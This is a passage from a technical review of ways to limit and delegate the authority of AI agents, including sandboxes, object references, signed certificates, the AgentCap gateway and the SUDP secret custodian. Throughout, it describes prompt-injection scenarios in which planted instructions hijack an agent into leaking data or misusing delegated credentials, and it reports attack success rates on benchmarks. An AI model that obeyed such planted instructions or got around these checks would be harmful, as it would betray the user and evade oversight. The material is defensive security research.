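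Dynamic Workers, the feature that creates these sandboxes, entered open beta for paying customers in March 2026. Each sandbox starts in a few milliseconds, so an application can create a new one for every piece of code and give it only the references that code needs.

### One call from start to finish

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes the parts of the system in detail. If Alice's planner used it to update a file, the call would go as follows:

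1. Alice's application sets up a connector for the folder service, including the access token the service requires. The model sees a single tool, which accepts code, and the names of the available connectors.
2. The model writes a short program that searches for suitable methods and retrieves their documentation.
3. It then writes a function that calls the connector's update method with the new text.
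4. Code Mode starts a sandbox and runs the function. The sandbox contains an object named `folder`, but no token.
5. When the function calls the update method, the sandbox sends a message to the runtime outside. The runtime records the method and its arguments, and checks whether the method needs approval.
6. If it does, the runtime stops the function, and the application can show Alice the method and its arguments. Once she approves, the runtime runs the same code again from the beginning. Calls that finished the first time return their recorded results, and the approved call goes ahead.
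7. The connector sends the request to the folder service with the access token, and the service checks the token as usual.
8. The service's answer goes back to the function, and the function's result goes to the model.

An attacker who copied the sandbox's contents to another machine would get the code and some data, but nothing that the folder service would accept. Varda and Pai conclude that the model cannot write code that leaks keys, which is true of the keys that the supervisor holds but not of keys that appear in the data, such as the API tokens that Cloudflare's customers had pasted into support requests. A program that could read those requests could copy the tokens into its result.

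When Alice changes "edit" to "read", her application can stop offering the update method or make the connector reject calls to it. The developer has to link the connector to her current settings, because Code Mode has no record of what she allows. Code the application has saved for reuse contains the connector's name but no reference to it, so it cannot restore access to a connector the application has removed.

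Suppose the function reads a document and then waits a day for approval to change another one. If Alice withdraws permission to read the first document during that day, the replay in step 6 will still give the function the recorded text when it resumes. Cloudflare allows connectors to repeat a read instead of storing its result, and a repeated read could apply her new settings.

Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (2026), argue that a purpose-built object is easier to restrict than ordinary web requests. A filter for web requests must interpret every address, header and parameter to decide which requests to block, whereas a developer writing an object can leave out the methods that the agent should not have. The post quotes a customer, Zite, that runs millions of requests a day on Dynamic Workers, so the design works at a substantial scale. The post reports no tests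 with hijacked agents.

### References between machines

The sandbox and its supervisor usually run on the same machine, but Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) introduces an open-source protocol for carrying references over a network. Each side of a connection keeps a table of the objects it has made available to the other, and a message identifies an object by its number in the table, such as −1. Anyone could guess that number, but it has no meaning outside the connection.

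In Cloudflare's example, a client calls `authenticate()` with an API key. The server checks the key and returns a session object, and the client makes its later calls through that object without sending the key again. The client cannot forge a session object, because the server accepts references only to objects it has put in the table.

The table lasts only as long as the connection. If the connection drops, the client needs the API key again to start a new session. When a client sends a single batch of requests instead of keeping a connection open, the references stop working as soon as the batch ends. An agent that must keep working after a disconnection therefore needs a secret, or a supervisor that holds one and reconnects for it.

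A live session can also become outdated. The session object in the example stores the user's name after the first check. If Alice cancelled the API key five minutes later, the session would keep working unless the server closed it or checked her current settings at each call.

Miller's thesis describes an earlier solution to disconnection in E, a language built around object capabilities. An authorised program can turn a live reference into a string that starts with `captp://` and contains three items:

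- an identifier for the host, which the recipient can check against the host's public key
- places to look for the host on the network
- a secret number, called a Swiss number, that identifies the object

To restore the reference, a program finds the host, confirms its key, sets up an encrypted connection and only then reveals the secret number. Anyone who obtains the string can do the same, so it works like a bearer token and fails the theft test. If the string leads to a forwarder, Alice can still turn off access, so it passes the edit test.

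OCapN (Object Capability Network) is a project to develop a common protocol that lets programs in different languages exchange references. Its draft specifications build on the same ideas as E and also distinguish live references from strings that a program can store. Cap'n Web is a different protocol. Cloudflare called it highly experimental at its release but was already using it in one of its developer tools.

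### L3M: references for agents that write their own tools

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a research runtime from Amazon that applies object-capability rules to agents that extend their own software. The runtime is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A human writes a grant listing what the first agent may use, such as certain directories and websites. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a value for each kind of access in the grant. The paper calls these values tokens, but they differ from the strings that web services accept because only one part of the program can construct each type.

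Every operation that affects files, the network or other programs needs the matching token. For example, the function that fetches a web page requires a network token that lists the permitted sites. The runtime offers the model only the tools whose tokens the agent has.

An agent can also write a new tool as a small Lean program. The program declares the kinds of access it uses, and Lean's type checker rejects the program if it uses any others. The program then runs with tokens that the agent already holds, so writing a tool doesn't increase the agent's authority. If an agent creates another agent, the runtime refuses any request to give the new agent a wider grant than its creator's.

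Eisenach and colleagues assume that the model obeys a planted instruction, then prove limits on what the model can do. One theorem shows that a file tool cannot use a path that leads out of the agent's directories, and another shows that the runtime creates tokens only for access that the grant includes. Each theorem covers an individual check, not a whole session. The rule against forging tokens depends on a tool that inspects the code during each build, and the researchers have not proved that tool correct.

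The paper also suggests a way to handle untrusted text. Suppose an agent has to decide whether bug reports describe a certain fault. A program gives each report to a new subagent that has no access to project files or the network, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the answer. A malicious report can take over its subagent, so the answer may be wrong, but the report can influence the main agent only through that one word. The word carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information if timing reveals nothing else.

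To measure how much these restrictions cost, the researchers ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line. Every setup used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task:

| Setup | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with restricted tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with restricted tools, no agent-written tools | 24.3% |

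The restricted tools either have effects that the runtime can undo or use tokens that limit their reach. The fairest comparison is between the second and third setups, which differ mainly in whether the agent has a shell. Without a shell, L3M kept about two-thirds of its success rate, but the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. Letting agents write their own tools added less than three percentage points, or one task out of 37. Claude Code leads partly because it is more mature, since nobody had tuned L3M for performance, and partly because its shell could reach the internet.

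These experiments measured the overhead of the restrictions. They did not test attacks or measure how soon a running agent loses access after a human edits its grant. L3M also does not eliminate credentials entirely. When a tool uses Amazon's cloud services, the runtime gives the tool the actual credential values.

### Limits of live references

**The runtime has to be trustworthy.** A flaw in it could let a program escape its sandbox and reach everything the supervisor holds. Cloudflare's sandboxes rely on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in the software that separates virtual machines, so Cloudflare adds more layers of protection and installs V8's security fixes within hours. L3M relies on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs. When references cross a network, each machine can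 misuse the references its own objects hold. Miller notes that a compromised machine gains no other references, which limits the damage.

**Existing services use tokens.** The folder service doesn't check Alice's forwarders and will accept a valid token from anyone. The supervisor's token may also allow more than the planner's references do. If someone steals the token, turning off the forwarders won't stop them, and Alice has to cancel the token itself. Live references therefore control what happens between the agent and the supervisor, while the supervisor's connection to the service works much as before.

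**Object references make it harder to list who has access.** Alice can query a relationship record for every agent that can edit her folder, but object references have no central list. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a capability system give a security officer a list of everyone with access to an object. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would leave out anyone whose access comes only through a forwarder. If Alice followed good practice and gave the planner a forwarder to limit its access, the list would include her but not the planner.

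A forwarder can log each request, but if the planner and the reader share a forwarder, the log doesn't show which of them made the request. Redell suggested a separate caretaker for each recipient. Alice can do that for the agents she appoints herself, but she can't make the planner do the same when it passes its reference on.

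## What do signed capability certificates gain and lose?

A live reference works only inside the system that protects it. To use a service that somebody else runs, an agent generally needs something the service can check for itself. A capability certificate lists the permissions and carries a signature showing that the right party granted them. The service can accept the agent's request without access to Alice's settings, but Alice cannot edit the planner's copy of the certificate.

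### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced one of the simplest designs, intended to improve on web cookies, which the paper describes as easy to steal and too broad in what they allow. A macaroon contains restrictions, called caveats, that any holder can add to but no holder can remove.

The design relies on a keyed hash (HMAC), a calculation that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the key. For Alice's agents, it would work as follows:

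1. The folder service chooses a secret key *k* and an identifier, "grant 17". It calculates the first signature, *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "grant 17").
2. It adds a caveat, using the previous signature as the key: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "folder = project").
3. It adds another in the same way: *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "action = read or edit"). The planner receives the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but not *k*, *s*₀ or *s*₁.
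4. The planner wants to give the reader less. It calculates *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "action = read") and *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, "time is before 15:00"), then gives the reader the identifier, all four caveats and *s*₄.
5. The reader sends these to the folder service with its request. The service finds *k* from the identifier, repeats the five calculations and compares the result with *s*₄. If they match, it checks that every caveat holds.

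Every caveat must hold, so adding one can only narrow the permission. To remove "action = read", the reader would need *s*₂, which it cannot compute from *s*₄. The planner still has *s*₂ and can keep editing.

The planner did all this without contacting the folder service and without a key of its own. But a macaroon is a bearer token unless a caveat ties it to something else, so a thief could use the reader's copy until 15:00. Checking a macaroon also requires *k*, and anyone with *k* can create macaroons with any permissions they like. The folder service therefore cannot let another company check its macaroons without letting that company issue them too.

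Alice can withdraw the grant by having the folder service delete *k*, which invalidates every macaroon that descends from grant 17, including the reader's. A caveat can also require recent confirmation from another server, such as one where Alice keeps a list of her current agents. She could then stop an agent by editing the list, but the agents could not work for long without reaching that server.

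### Chains of public-key signatures

Public-key signatures let a service check certificates without being able to issue them. Alice signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify her signature. A chain for her agents might contain two certificates:

- Alice certifies that the planner's key may read and edit the project folder until Friday.
- The planner certifies that the reader's key may read the folder until Thursday.

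The reader signs its request and sends it with both certificates. The folder service checks that Alice controls the folder, that the planner's key signed the reader's certificate, and that this certificate grants no permissions or time beyond the planner's own. It also checks that the reader's key signed the request, so a thief who has only the certificates cannot use them.

Zagidulin and Caballero compare three formats that work this way. Authorization Capabilities (zCaps) use common web formats. The User-Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) identifies each certificate by a hash of its contents. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), a DIF specification, places a zCap inside a Verifiable Credential, a standard format for signed claims such as diplomas.

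The formats narrow permissions differently. A zCap can be narrowed by extending its web address, so a planner with a certificate for `/project` could pass on one for `/project/budget`. UCAN narrows commands, so `/crud` can become `/crud/read`. In KYA-OS, the target, typically a whole server, must stay the same at every step. An agent can pass on fewer actions, an earlier end date or a lower spending limit, but it can pass on access to a single folder only if the server has separate action names for that folder.

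Biscuit, an open-source format, combines features of macaroons and public-key chains. Each block of a token contains a public key for checking the next block. The token also includes the private key that matches the last block's public key, so its holder can add another block. Services can check the token without a shared secret. The token's restrictions are short logical rules, which can express more than a list of actions and dates. Like a macaroon, a basic Biscuit token works for whoever presents it.

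Some specialists object to KYA-OS's use of Verifiable Credentials. In *Signs of adoption of CCG specifications*, Karp (2025) called it a mistake to use them for agents' permissions, and Manu Sporny, an editor of the Verifiable Credentials standard, agreed. Software for these credentials normally checks whether the issuer is trusted, so it could treat "this agent may transfer funds" much like "this agent works for Acme". KYA-OS reduces this risk by requiring a special credential type with no extra claims. Zagidulin and Caballero add that ordinary credential software checks documents one at a time, so KYA-OS needed its own code to check chains. In return, KYA-OS identifies the person or organisation responsible for an agent, which zCaps and UCAN leave to other systems.

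### Delegating without a server

With any of these formats, the planner can appoint the reader by signing a document, even without a network connection. OAuth token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server for each appointment, and a shared record requires a write.

This is most useful between organisations. Suppose the reader belongs to a translation company. The planner needs only the reader's public key, and neither company has to open an account with the other. The folder service doesn't need a record of the translation company either, because the chain leads back to Alice.

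The service may still need the network to check the chain. It needs the public key of everyone who signed a certificate. Some identifiers contain the key, while others require a lookup unless the service has a saved copy. The service also has to obtain the certificates. A zCap request must include the whole chain. A UCAN request can refer to certificates by their hashes, and the service then finds them in a local store or on the network. A KYA-OS request contains a reference to a chain in a registry, so a company that doesn't run the registry has to reach it and trust it. Zagidulin and Caballero therefore rate KYA-OS as only partly verifiable on the spot. The first KYA-OS certificate also normally comes from a server, after the user has approved the request on a consent page.

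The chain shows who delegated to whom. If the planner hires three companies in turn, each company that carries the chain can see which companies came before it. Using a new key for each delegation hides most of this, because an outsider sees only keys that appear nowhere else.

Certificates don't by themselves keep the signing key away from the agent, and an agent that holds its own key fails the theft test. In KYA-OS, the agent's process holds the key by default. With zCaps and UCAN, whoever deploys them decides who holds the key.

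### Taking a certificate back

To replace "edit" with "read", Alice has to get the folder service to refuse the planner's old certificate. Zagidulin and Caballero found that revocation works quite differently in the three formats:

| | zCaps | UCAN | KYA-OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke a certificate | Anyone in the chain, including the holder | Anyone in the chain, including the holder | Its issuer or anyone higher in the chain, but not the holder |
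| Where the revocation goes | To the service that controls the resource | To the checking service's store, by a route each deployment chooses | To a status list that the issuer publishes |
| What happens if it cannot get through | The certificate works until it expires | The specification does not define this | The service treats an unreachable list as a revocation |

The zCap arrangement is the simplest for Alice. The folder service checks its own list of revoked certificates, so her revocation can apply from the next request. Every delegated zCap must have an expiry date, and the service can delete an entry from its list once that certificate has expired. The list is in effect a small authority record that contains only revocations. If the service runs on many machines, updates to the list take time to reach them all, as with any shared record.

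KYA-OS errs towards refusing access, so it will refuse more valid requests as chains grow. Suppose a chain has four certificates from different issuers, and each issuer's status list is available 99.9% of the time. If the outages are independent and the service keeps no saved copies, at least one list will be unreachable about 0.4% of the time, or almost three hours in a 30-day month. Another drawback is that holders cannot revoke their own certificates. If the reader's operator discovers that someone has stolen the reader's key, the operator has to ask the planner or Alice to revoke the certificate.

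In all three formats, revoking a certificate also disables those that depend on it. If Alice gives the planner one certificate for both reading and editing, and later revokes it to stop the planner from editing, she also stops the reader, whose certificate depends on it. She can avoid this by issuing separate certificates for reading and editing at the start. If the planner passes on only the one for reading, Alice can revoke the one for editing without affecting the reader. UCAN encourages this because each certificate names only one command, whereas a zCap can list several actions.

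### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a certificate for each tool call and checks the whole chain every time. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine outside the language model then decides whether to issue a signed token. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The engine does not issue it if the recipient's name appeared only in untrusted text, such as a note in a transaction record.

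An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. Writing *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the number of calls, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for the number of further delegations allowed, the new token's values (marked ′) must satisfy:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

A gateway in front of the tools checks each call. It works back from the calling agent's token to the original, checking the signature, limits and any revocation at every step without relying on earlier results. If someone revokes the planner agent's token, the reader agent's next call fails even though the reader agent's own token has not changed.

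Because the rule requires the action to stay the same, the planner cannot turn a token for editing into one for reading, and needs a separate reading token to pass on. The rule also compares each new token only with its parent, so by itself it would let an agent with a budget of ten calls give ten to each of two others. To prevent this, the gateway would have to count their calls together, much as Zhu and Wang's ledger does for agents that split.

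Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of attacks that plant malicious instructions in material an agent reads. AgentDojo supplied 949 attacks and InjecAgent 1,054. The success rates were:

| Test and model | Attacks, without AgentCap | Attacks, with AgentCap | User's task, without AgentCap | User's task, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
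| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

The last two columns show how often the agent completed the user's task during an attack. Without an attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some attacks that still worked against GPT-4o were meant to produce a misleading answer instead of a tool call, so the gateway had nothing to block. Others used arguments or sources that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted.

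The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tools' specifications and the descriptions of the users' tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests, but a company would seldom know its agents' tasks so well in advance. They also ran each setting only once.

These results mostly reflect the policy engine, since both collections test one agent at a time and involve no delegation. In smaller tests of delegation chains, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds, so rechecking every step need not slow an agent noticeably. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run organisations to future work, although certificates have their clearest advantage there.

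### Which permission does a request use?

An agent can present a genuine, unexpired certificate and still be using the wrong one. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, argues that this problem affects any system that looks only at what an agent possesses. The central theorem concerns a user who sends a request to a deputy, and an operation *o* on a resource *r*. It assumes that:

- the permissions behind the user's request do not include (*o*, *r*)
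- the deputy has permission for (*o*, *r*) from another source, such as its own account or a certificate from somebody else
- the deputy may choose among its sources without regard to the request it is working on
- the check asks only whether the deputy has a source that covers (*o*, *r*)

Under these assumptions, the user's request can cause the deputy to carry out (*o*, *r*), and the check will allow it. Gallo calls this authority mixing. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The deputy presents its other permission, and the check has no information about why it does so.

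According to another theorem in the paper, no system can ignore a request's history, let agents hold their own permissions alongside those of the request, and also rule out confused deputies. Gallo would take the history into account. Each step would have to prove that it continues the previous one, and it still could not add permissions.

Defenders of capabilities reject the assumption that the deputy chooses freely. Karp (2022) argued on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list that there is no confused deputy if the user designates the resource with a credential that includes the authorisation. Karp added that it would not be enough for the deputy to submit the user's general credential, because the deputy could then use any of the user's permissions. A mix-up would also remain possible whenever a request had more than one argument.

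Gallo accepts that a capability prevents the problem within a single call, and adds in a later paper that the result does not cover capability systems that check an equivalent condition on a request's history. The remaining disagreement is about agents that store certificates and use them later, over several steps.

Suppose the reader has a certificate from Alice for the project folder and another from Bob for the payroll folder. A planted instruction leads the planner, which is working for Alice, to ask the reader to summarise a salary file. If the reader's software looks for any certificate that matches the file's name, it finds Bob's, and the folder service lets it open the file. All of Gallo's assumptions hold in this case. If the planner has to send a certificate for the file, the request fails because the planner has none for payroll. Gallo's rule would also block the request, since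 Alice's task began without permission to read payroll.

The outcome is different if the planted instruction is in a document the reader itself opens. A hijacked reader can deliberately choose Bob's certificate, and a check of the certificate alone will pass. Gallo's rule would refuse the request, provided the system correctly linked it to Alice's task. But Gallo acknowledges that a manipulated agent might present the action as a new task, and leaves the surrounding system to detect this. The paper does not specify how to build the proofs that link one step to the next.

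AgentCap partly addresses this in practice by tying each token to a session, so a token from a session for Bob does not work in a session for Alice. Starting a new reader for each job, as with live references, has much the same effect.

Capability specialists do not claim that every capability system is safe from confused deputies. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a discussion group for a proof that such a system could not contain one. William Leslie replied that a programmer can easily create one by putting a deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose among them. Mark Miller answered that the argument in *Capability Myths Demolished* covers only deputies that identify things solely by object capabilities. Many ordinary programs do not meet this condition, though Miller thought most would still not be vulnerable. An agent that takes instructions in plain language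 does not meet it either, because a sentence can name a file without supplying a capability.

Confusion can also arise when both permissions concern the same resource. An example from *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026) applies to the reader. Suppose Alice lets the reader query a database and Bob lets it update the same database. The reader calls a service that queries its first argument and updates its second, and passes the database's name as both. The service receives both certificates but cannot tell which belongs to which argument. If it guesses wrongly, the call fails, even though the reader has every permission it needs. Identifying each certificate by its hash, as UCAN allows, removes the ambiguity. Karp considers this a corner case and took months to find it.

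In *Certificate capabilities*, Karp (2026) discusses whether an agent should be able to use a certificate that covers several resources. Karp reports advising holders to issue themselves a narrower certificate for the one resource they need. This adds a signature and another step to check, and Karp could not find a convincing argument that it was necessary for a direct request. Matt Rice, another participant, saw more danger in passing broad certificates on, since sharing the whole certificate is easier than writing a new one for a single resource.

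Combining permissions from two people can also be legitimate. Daniel Hardman, quoted by Kesselman (2025) on a W3C mailing list, described a worker who needs access to computer systems from Alice and access to the building from Bob. Hardman argued that Alice must never assume that the permissions she grants are the only ones her delegate has. If she wants to prevent a particular combination, she has to find out what Bob has granted and ask him to cooperate. Under Gallo's rule, the worker could begin a task with both permissions, but could not add Bob's partway through a task that began with only Alice's. Gallo leaves the question of how to join separate tasks for later work.

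### Should Alice be able to forbid further delegation?

Alice may want to stop the reader from passing its access to anyone else. SPKI, a certificate system from the 1990s, has a setting for this, and other systems limit how long a chain of delegations can be. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such limits often make a system less secure.

In one of Karp's examples, an agent is allowed to query and update a database but has reached the delegation limit. It wants to run a query with a program that it does not fully trust. It would be safest to give the program permission only to query, but the limit forbids this. The agent may instead hand over its own credential, which also permits updates, and the log will no longer show which of them acted. Setting a limit also requires knowing how other organisations work. A maximum of three steps might suit everyone until one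 company adds a step for its security team to countersign requests.

Karp suggests replacing bans on delegation with a request, "Please do not delegate", and a place to record the reason for any exception. Zagidulin and Caballero also consider bans a mistake, but they found no format that can express such a request. zCaps, UCAN and KYA-OS have no standard way to ban delegation either, although a service using zCaps or KYA-OS can refuse delegation chains it considers too long.

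Karp's proposal depends on people generally wanting to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs. That assumption is less reliable for an agent that a planted instruction can redirect. AgentCap instead puts a limit on further delegation in each delegated token. This bounds the length of every delegation chain, but does not by itself limit how many helpers a hijacked agent can appoint directly.

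If a separate component holds the reader's key, the reader cannot share that key to get around a ban, but it can still fetch data for another agent.

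## Can an agent use a secret that it never holds?

Certificates and live references help only where a service accepts them, and most online services still require an API key or an OAuth token. For Alice's planner to send messages through an ordinary messaging service, something has to present her token. A custodian can present it without giving it to the agent.

### A proxy that adds the key

The simplest custodian is a credential proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. The planner sends a request without a credential. The proxy checks that the destination is on a list of allowed addresses, adds the credential, forwards the request and passes back the reply. *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for companies that run Claude Code or build their own agents, recommends this arrangement. The company can then keep its credentials in one place and log every request.

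Encryption complicates this, because the proxy cannot add a token to a request that it cannot read. One solution is to give the agent a tool that calls a program outside its sandbox, which then makes the authenticated request. Cloudflare's bindings work similarly. Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic and re-encrypt it. The company then has to install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that the agent's software trusts it. Some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the company also has to redirect or block their traffic.

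Several products include such a proxy. In NemoClaw, described in NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026), the agent sends its language model requests to a local address, and software outside the sandbox adds the model provider's key. IronClaw, an open-source system for running agents, encrypts stored secrets and adds them to a tool's requests outside that tool's sandbox.

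A proxy is of little use if the agent can find the same secrets elsewhere. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose keys in configuration files. The theft test also depends on who can reach the proxy. If the agent's only connection is a socket to a proxy on the same machine, a thief who copies the agent elsewhere can't use the proxy, but if the proxy accepts requests from anywhere on the company network, a thief on that network could.

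### What a hijacked agent can still ask for

The proxy adds the token to any request that its rules allow, including one prompted by a planted instruction. Suppose a document tells the planner to send the project budget to a stranger, Mallory. The messaging service is on the list of allowed addresses, so the proxy becomes a confused deputy: it adds Alice's token, and Mallory receives the budget. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any address on the list. It also warns that code in its basic sandbox may be able to reach addresses that are not on the list, because by default the sandbox's proxy checks only the host name the program supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic.

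Stricter rules would help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits should cover the details of each call, such as the recipient, file path or amount of money. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) criticises common agent frameworks for treating access to a tool as permission for whatever the agent does with it. Alice's company could let the proxy send messages only to her colleagues, but someone would have to write that rule and update it whenever she needed to contact anyone else. The custodian could instead ask Alice about each message.

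### The Agent Secret Use problem

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines the Agent Secret Use problem, which such a custodian has to solve. The problem is to let an untrusted agent cause operations that its user has authorised without giving the agent reusable authority over the service. Reusable authority is the ability to cause more than one operation at the service, either with the secret itself or with anything derived from it that the service accepts. A one-hour OAuth token gives its holder reusable authority because the holder can use it many times before it expires.

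The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) has three parties. The requester is normally an agent, and the authoriser is normally a person with a phone or laptop. The custodian can be a program on the user's computer, a hosted service or part of the operating system, as long as nothing the language model influences can control it.

Alice first registers a passkey, a signing key that stays inside her phone and works only after she confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. The custodian encrypts its stored secrets with a key *K*, then encrypts *K* with a second key that it can get only with the help of her passkey. It then erases both keys, keeping only the encrypted copy of *K*. From then on, the custodian can't decrypt the secrets unless Alice approves a request. Her passkey must be able to produce encryption keys as well as signatures, and not all passkeys can.

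### One message from start to finish

Suppose the planner wants to tell Bob that a draft is ready. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The planner makes its usual call to the messaging service, with a label where the token would go. The label identifies Alice's token but gives no access to anything.
2. Software outside the agent turns the call into an exact description, *o*: use Alice's messaging token to send "The draft is ready" to Bob, once, within five minutes. The custodian chooses a random number, *r*, which is valid for a few minutes, and sends *o* and *r* to Alice's phone.
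3. The phone displays the description. When Alice approves it, her passkey signs the value *β* = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and the label is a fixed piece of text that marks the signature's purpose. The same confirmation produces the key that unlocks *K*.
4. The phone sends the description, *r*, the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian in encrypted form.
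5. The custodian crosses *r* off its list of valid numbers and checks that the approval has not expired. It then calculates *β* again from the description it received, and checks Alice's signature against the result.
6. The custodian unlocks its store, takes out the token and sends the message. The planner receives only the result.

If a hijacked planner changed "Bob" to "Mallory" after Alice approved, H(*o*) and therefore *β* would change, and her signature would no longer match. The planner can't sign the new description because it has no access to her passkey. If it resubmits the original approval to send Bob a second message, the custodian rejects it because *r* is no longer on its list. The custodian removes *r* even when a later check fails, so an attacker can't keep trying variations on the same approval.

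The planner can also name Mallory in its original proposal. The phone then displays Mallory's name, and if Alice approves without noticing, every check succeeds.

The description must include everything that matters. If it left out attachments, the planner could get approval for a harmless sentence and then attach the budget. The phone must display the description faithfully, and the custodian must not accept more details from the planner after approval. Both must also encode the description in exactly the same way, and different descriptions must have different encodings. Otherwise, a signature on one description could be valid for another.

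A description can also change its meaning between approval and use. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose recipient's contact details have changed. If Alice approves a message to the design team's mailing list and somebody then adds Mallory to the list, the signature is still valid.

When the planner runs in the cloud and Alice uses her phone, the planner can carry the encrypted approval to the custodian without being able to read it. This is safe only if the phone has the custodian's genuine public key. If an attacker substituted their own key, the phone would encrypt the approval for the attacker, who could read the unlocking key inside it. An attacker who also had a copy of the custodian's stored data could then decrypt Alice's secrets.

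### Seven security properties

The table below lists seven properties that a solution to the Agent Secret Use problem might have. The first four are enough to solve the problem as Yu and colleagues define it. The other three protect the secrets from someone who gains access to the custodian.

| Property | What it means | What it depends on in SUDP |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval from the user | The passkey's signature |
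| Operation binding | Approval for one operation cannot start a different one | The description's hash inside the signature |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the approved time or number of uses | The random number and the custodian's own records |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent does not reveal the secret | The secret stays outside the agent |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the custodian's stored data does not reveal the secret | A key that requires the user's passkey |
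| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory during an operation does not reveal the secret | Special hardware |
| Rotation forward secrecy | Secret material stolen in one period does not expose that of another | New encryption keys, and a new token from the service |

SUDP by itself provides all of these except memory protection. The custodian has to decrypt the token to use it, so anyone who can read its memory at that moment can copy the token. A trusted execution environment, a protected area that some processors offer, can hide the custodian's memory from other software on the machine.

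The last property also depends on the messaging service. When the custodian changes its encryption keys, it may re-encrypt the same messaging token, and a thief who copied the token earlier can keep using it. To prevent this, the service has to issue a new token and cancel the old one.

Yu and colleagues prove these properties, assuming that the standard cryptographic methods are secure and the custodian follows the protocol. They have not yet checked the proofs with automated tools.

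### How other designs compare

Yu and colleagues rated SUDP and ten alternatives. In the table below, "partly" means that the property is claimed for a system but depends on outside technology or an optional setup.

| Design | Traceable approval | Bound to one operation | Limits on use | Safe if agent is hijacked | Safe if storage is copied | Safe if memory is read | Safe across rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
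| Ordinary bearer token | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Vault's agent pattern | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Aegis | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Claude Agent SDK proxy | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| IronClaw | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Five delegation token schemes | Partly or yes | No or partly | No or partly | No | No | No | No |
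| SUDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Aegis is an open-source credential proxy, and Anthropic's guide describes the Claude Agent SDK proxy. The proxies keep secrets away from the agent but do not prompt the user about particular operations. The five token schemes, which include the three-token proposal by South and colleagues, record what the user authorised but leave the agent with a credential it can reuse.

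The authors chose the properties and rated their own protocol, so its first place is to be expected. They applied strict definitions to public documentation. A "no" means that the documentation did not establish the property, so the system may still have it. They say that the table is not a general ranking of security. It leaves out how often people must approve actions and how much each system has been used.

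Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing secrets, does not score higher for protection against a hijacked agent because the agent still holds credentials. In the pattern that Lynch and Panchal describe in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, the agent exchanges the user's token for one that identifies both the user and the agent, and passes it to a separate tool server. The tool server presents this token to Vault, which issues a short-lived database password according to the user's groups. The language model never handles the password, but the agent's software holds the exchanged token and a secret for obtaining more of them. In the guide's example, the token lasts about 85 minutes. The agent asks for permission to read products, but the token it receives also lists permission to change and delete them.

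HashiCorp has also announced a way to limit each token to particular secrets and actions, such as reading one stored secret. This narrows what an agent can fetch from Vault, but whoever receives a secret can still use it for anything it permits.

### Time and attention

Yu and colleagues measured how much time the protocol adds. An ordinary call with a bearer token took 0.45 milliseconds on average, and a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds. These averages come from 100 calls on a single server, with no network between the parties. A program stood in for Alice's passkey and approved instantly. If Alice took five seconds to read and approve a message, her approval would take about 4,000 times as long as the measured SUDP call.

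A planner that sent 40 messages a day would take just over three minutes of Alice's time at that rate, but it would interrupt her 40 times. People who get frequent requests tend to start approving them without reading them, and the protocol carries out whatever Alice signs. The paper includes no user tests and lists the burden of approval under realistic conditions as an open question.

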